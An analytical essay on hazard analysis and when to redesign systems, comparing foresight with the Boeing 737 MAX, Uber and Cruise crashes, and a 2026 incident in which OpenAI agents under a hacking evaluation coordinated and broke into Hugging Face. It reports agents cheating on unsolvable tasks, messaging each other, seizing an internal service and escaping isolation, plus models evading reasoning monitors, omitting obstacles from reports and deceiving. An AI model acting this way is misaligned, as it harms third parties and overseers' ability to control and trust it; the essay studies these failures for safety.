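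OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits which dangers it formally tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm has to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude far-fetched scenarios, but requiring a risk to be measurable could also exclude a real danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards on a separate list for research because they did not yet meet its criteria.

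A company should at least ask whether each step in the scenario is possible and which step would be easiest to block. If the model could do catastrophic harm only by reaching the internet during training, the company can cut off its access without knowing how likely the harm is. If the scenario is too vague to show which step to block, it's reasonable to ask for more detail before redesigning anything. The decision is harder when the scenario is detailed but the company can neither test nor block it. The argument for not building the system then seems stronger to the extent that the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

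### The Boeing 737 MAX

A team that redesigns a system also has to review its old failure scenarios. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when a team doesn't. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how MCAS changed during development. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. At first, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline flights don't normally encounter. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds,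 Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

MCAS used the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air to determine when to activate. The 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and its pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the 737 MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

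That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot did so with help from a colleague, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked at the time whether Boeing should put the failure in the catastrophic class. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding almost word for word in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, both before and after it gave MCAS more power. The committee found no sign that the FAA ever received the finding.

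In June 2016, a test pilot noticed that MCAS was working against his adjustments. At a meeting later that month, Boeing staff discussed what would happen if a false sensor reading activated MCAS. They expected other systems to react to the false reading as well, considered the effect of MCAS small in comparison, and concluded that there was "no need to redesign". They also decided against more flight tests.

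Boeing's staff had thought of a scenario close to the one that later killed people, but they dismissed it because of what they assumed the rest of the aircraft and the pilots would do. US accident investigators found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had considered how the many alarms from a faulty sensor would affect pilots. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Boeing had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation, but investigators found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column was too heavy to move.

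An international review found that Boeing had not updated the preliminary safety assessment to describe the new low-speed role. Boeing replied to the committee that it had told regulators about the change many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. An unfinished FAA review also found no breach of the rules. But a company can tell regulators about a new limit without working through the old failure scenarios again using that limit.

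Reopening the analysis could have been expensive. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, its employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

If the hospital records which parts of the design each scenario depends on, it can tell which scenarios to review when the design changes. Suppose it later lets the assistant renew routine prescriptions without asking the pharmacist. Even though the model is the same, the hospital should review every scenario on the list that ends with "the pharmacist notices." It should also reconsider any safeguard it rejected because the pharmacist made it unnecessary.

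### Redesigning trained behaviour

When Boeing's engineers raised the limit on how far the 737 MAX's MCAS software could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, they knew exactly what they had changed. An AI developer has no such setting for a model's tendency to deceive people. The developer can change the training data, the rewards, the architecture, or what the model is connected to, but only changes to the connections have effects that engineers can largely predict by inspecting the design.

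Retraining is hard to place in the order of precedence because it counts as a redesign and may remove a hazard completely, but the developer can judge its success only by testing. If the dosing assistant instead stops receiving doctors' notes, a technician can confirm the change by reading the code. But the hospital would lose any useful information in the notes, such as an allergy recorded nowhere else.

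*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team* (2017) lists discoveries that might make developers stop and rebuild a very capable system. For example, they might want an alarm for certain kinds of reasoning but find that the reasoning is spread across too many parts of the system for any monitor to follow. Or they might stop the system from thinking about how to deceive people and find that it can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions.

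The list also includes a warning that if developers keep removing the symptoms of a problem instead of its cause, their detectors will eventually stop going off even though the system is still unsafe. Its author calls the list narrow and incomplete, and it describes an imaginary system. But the warning fits Christiano's point that penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a design that lets people monitor the system. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assessing significant new algorithms for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. This is close to the top of the order of precedence because the company can reject an unsuitable method before it has a trained model to repair.

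OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings from OpenAI's documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most. That prediction may be too pessimistic, because monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape. The findings don't establish what caused the change.

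### Foresight, test results and incidents

AI developers have recently paused, shelved or rebuilt several systems, but only some of these decisions came from imagining a failure in advance:

| Decision | Main prompt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI plans for new models to pose a "high" risk, December 2025 | Foresight |
| OpenAI pauses training and tightens its research environments, July and August 2026 | An incident, and early evidence about a new model |
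| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September 2026 | An incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Foresight, by its own account |

In the first case, Coulton (2025) reported in the Bloomberg news brief *OpenAI* that the company was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work and building safeguards in layers. Those preparations did not prevent the Hugging Face incident the following July. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused any work by frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access.

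In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident and to preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The second reason involved some foresight, since OpenAI acted before it was certain Astra had those abilities. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

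These changes were not enough. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty setting in the system that looks up web addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

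OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rebuilt environment. Frontier models now train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. A central system called Control Room must also approve each research task before a model can produce output. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails until the system is working again.

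Removing internet access is a redesign because it reduces the system's authority. It ranks higher in the order of precedence than watching a connected model for bad behaviour. But the September incident happened on a network that was already supposed to be isolated, so even a top-ranked remedy works only if engineers build it correctly.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before the public could use it. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Somebody at OpenAI must have imagined both kinds of behaviour beforehand, or the company would not have tested for them.

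In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards of security and alignment, not to any incident, in a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and revising its training data and environments. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

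This is the clearest case of a developer acting on foresight, although that year's incidents at Anthropic and other companies must have made the danger easier to imagine. Anthropic also acted voluntarily. Under the old pledge, outsiders could have asked whether its safeguards were adequate and insisted that it act on the answer. Now they depend more on the company's judgement, though the pledge was never a very strong guarantee because the company could drop it.

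A developer left to decide for itself has too little reason to redesign, because it pays for the delay while other people suffer much of the harm from a failure. With R = 1, k = 1 and H = 10, redesign is worthwhile if the scenario has more than about a 9% chance of being real. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, its threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Competition makes this worse by raising R. OpenAI has cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

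Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for that decision. Companies have taken some steps towards outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent organisations will get deep access to the company's models and systems, but doesn't mention any power to stop a training run. Amodei has proposed legislation that would give regulators that power, so that somebody who doesn't pay for the delay could decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

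## Three accidents compared with the analysis done beforehand

Anyone deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable has to trust that the list of scenarios includes every important one. One way to check is to compare accidents with the analysis done beforehand. Investigators have published long accounts of three accidents involving AI. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road in 2023, and agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026.

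For each accident, it helps to ask whether anyone had written the scenario down, whether a known method could have produced it from what people knew at the time, whether anyone had tested it, and whether it would have justified a redesign. The public record suggests these answers:

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down? | Yes, in operator training but not in the software's design | Unknown | In part; some of it had already happened |
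| Could a known method have found it? | Yes | Yes, in a general form | Yes for the escape, probably not for its scale |
| Tested? | Trainees practised with dummies | Unknown | Not on purpose, but earlier incidents exposed it |
| Grounds for redesign? | Yes | Probably | Yes, by early July |

### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing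 factor.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave her no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash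 less severe.

Uber's staff had thought of pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. They trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Yet the scenario had no effect on the software, so the operator was the main safeguard against hitting one.

The car also had Volvo's own automatic brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research organisation that re-created the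 crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

Several of the older methods could have exposed the problem. An STPA team would have written down what the operator knew during the one-second delay, and found that the system gave her no information. An FMEA team could have added a row for an operator who isn't watching, which was a plausible failure. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it rarely checked the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Research had long shown that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails.

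The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience doing so. This may explain why nobody compared the training course with the software's design.

Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian are consistent with a rate of up to about one such collision per 17,000 trips. The exercises with dummies measured only whether a trainee who expected an obstacle would react to it. The operator in Tempe had herself driven the route 73 times on software-assisted shifts.

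After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, removed the delay, changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when its label changed, and put a second operator back in the car. In a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact. Uber made these changes in response to this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well they would prevent others. The changes were ordinary engineering, and Uber was testing on public roads again after nine months. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it had also reduced its top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. The redesign probably slowed the project down, but it would still have been worth doing before anyone died.

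### Cruise's robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

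Cruise had intended the manoeuvre as a safety measure, but the car should have made an emergency stop instead. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent traced the mistake to the software failing to locate the woman, misjudging which part of the car had hit her, and getting the car's own position wrong. The car stopped after 20 feet because a wheel was slipping against her body, not because it had recognised a person. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

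Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They had a point about the details, since few analysts would list a woman being thrown into the robotaxi's lane by another car. But the dragging could have happened without the other car if the robotaxi had hit someone, the person had ended up underneath, and the robotaxi had then moved. A robotaxi company has to expect its cars to hit people occasionally, whoever is to blame.

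Described this way, the scenario is easy to produce with the third step of STPA. The analyst asks when the command to pull over would be unsafe, and one obvious answer is when somebody is under the car. The analyst then asks how the software would detect that. Often it wouldn't, because the car's body blocked some of its sensors' view of the area beside and beneath it. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them.

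Nobody outside Cruise knows whether its engineers had written this scenario down or tested it. The two reports exclude safety engineering from their scope, and Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software, so this was the kind of accident ISO 21448 covers.

Koopman argues that after such a collision, the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving, which would have been a simple change to the design. The staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already dragging her by then. Requiring their permission would have kept some cars in the road for longer, and city officials had already complained that Cruise's cars blocked traffic and emergency crews. But collisions with people are rare enough that the extra congestion would have been small, so the case for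 redesign is fairly strong even without knowing how often somebody would end up under a car.

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise says California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting that morning. An analysis that covered only the car would have missed this communication problem within Cruise.

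### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, so the harm came from the testing itself. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the test in an environment separated from its internal systems and the public internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI also assumed that each agent would work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, confirms that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents fully from one another.

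Both assumptions were wrong. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents found each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the others.

Most of the agents had started with tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They believed a grader would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Their motive isn't settled, because METR's researchers spent only six days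 at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's network controls show that it had considered unauthorised internet access beforehand. The company's report doesn't mention an earlier scenario in which agents cooperated. By July, though, nobody needed to imagine one:

- **May:** agents in training began leaving notes for each other. Late in the month, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
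- **27 June:** an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were doing similar things. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut it down and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

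The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were, although other staff had seen them weeks earlier. As at Cruise, the people who had the information were not the ones with the authority to act on it.

Before May, a HAZOP team could have found at least part of the scenario by asking, for each agent's connection to a shared service, what might pass through it "as well as" the intended traffic. Messages between agents are a reasonable answer. An analyst familiar with backup valves that share a defect would also have been suspicious of supposedly separate environments that shared services. Analysts would have been much less likely to predict that hundreds of agents would divide up the work, or that some would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, as METR found. But OpenAI didn't need to predict those details to keep the agents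 apart.

The case for redesign was strong by 7 July. OpenAI had repaired particular weaknesses, but the agents might find another. On the hospital's invented figures, a 9% chance of that would have justified a redesign. There was also reason to doubt the repairs because the agents had trained while they could communicate, and OpenAI could not remove that experience by closing a channel.

Other developers also had trouble with their test environments. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations that year. A wrong setting is about the easiest failure to foresee, since it needs only one row in an FMEA ("isolation is not switched on"). A team can also check for it before each run without a theory of how the model will behave.

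### Carelessness or surprise

Many people read the events of 2026 as a failure to take ordinary precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's own report recommends measures that companies have used against human intruders for decades, such as giving each program only the access it needs and not relying on any single barrier.

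Others think existing analysis would not have predicted the behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and attributes it to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. One of the independent investigators called it "absolutely wild" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer this account, but the investigator, an outside researcher who studies AI risks for a living, does not, so their surprise is some evidence that the usual analyses would have missed something.

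The two readings partly answer different questions. One is why nobody stopped the agents, even in June and early July, when doing so required no prediction. The other is why the agents behaved as they did, which the quality of the firewall doesn't explain. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

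It would help to know whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR thinks an inquiry should answer, but METR's own investigation did not cover training. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during the training runs behind the main model. If that is right, the company could have seen the trend by measuring it, even if nobody could have predicted it from theory. This favours the first reading, though OpenAI knew what to look for only after the attack.

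### Hindsight

That qualification applies to all three cases. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. The listed dates from May to July seem to lead directly to the Hugging Face incident because the list leaves out everything else OpenAI's staff were dealing with.

Suppose responders get 100 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and 99 turn out to be harmless. Someone who dismisses the one real alert has made a mistake, but perhaps not a foolish one. Stopping 100 evaluations to prevent one break-in may well be worth it, since a paused evaluation does little harm, but that depends on what share of these alerts are harmless, which OpenAI hasn't published.

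We can reduce the bias by relying on evidence recorded before the accident. This evidence is strongest against Uber. Its training course, its phone violations and its decision to remove the second operator all predate the crash, and its operators were constantly meeting pedestrians in the wrong place. We therefore don't need hindsight to pick that scenario out of a long list of remote possibilities. The evidence against OpenAI is nearly as good from late June onwards, but much weaker before May. For Cruise, there is almost no public evidence from before the crash, so the claim that STPA would have found the scenario rests on an analysis that starts from the known outcome.

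A better test would give analysts the original designs of ten systems, five of which later had accidents, without saying which five. The analysts would list and rank their scenarios, and someone else would check how often the real accident appeared and how many other scenarios ranked above it. Less well-known accidents would suit this test better than these three, because it would be hard to find analysts who didn't recognise these, and a language model would probably have been trained on accounts of them.

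### Accidents that never happened

Even a perfect study of these three cases couldn't show how much the analysis helps, because all three ended in accidents. Suppose investigators find that eight of ten projects that ended in accidents had no proper hazard analysis. If eight of ten similar projects without accidents also had none, the analysis would seem to have made no difference.

Successes are also hard to count. Google's engineers repaired the program that adds road closures to Google Maps, so nobody will know whether it would have sent drivers across a parade. The repair might have prevented a death, or someone might have noticed the flaw in the first week, before it did any harm. A company that redesigns a system because of a failure scenario knows what the redesign cost but usually can't prove that it was necessary.

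Comparing similar systems with different designs is a partial substitute. The Air Force tanker and the 737 MAX had different versions of MCAS, but the two aircraft differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Robotaxi companies could provide a better one if some made their cars wait for permission to move after a collision and others let them pull over. The companies would have to publish how often each design moved a car with somebody trapped underneath or left a car blocking an ambulance. They would also need to record, before any accident, which scenario led them to choose their design.
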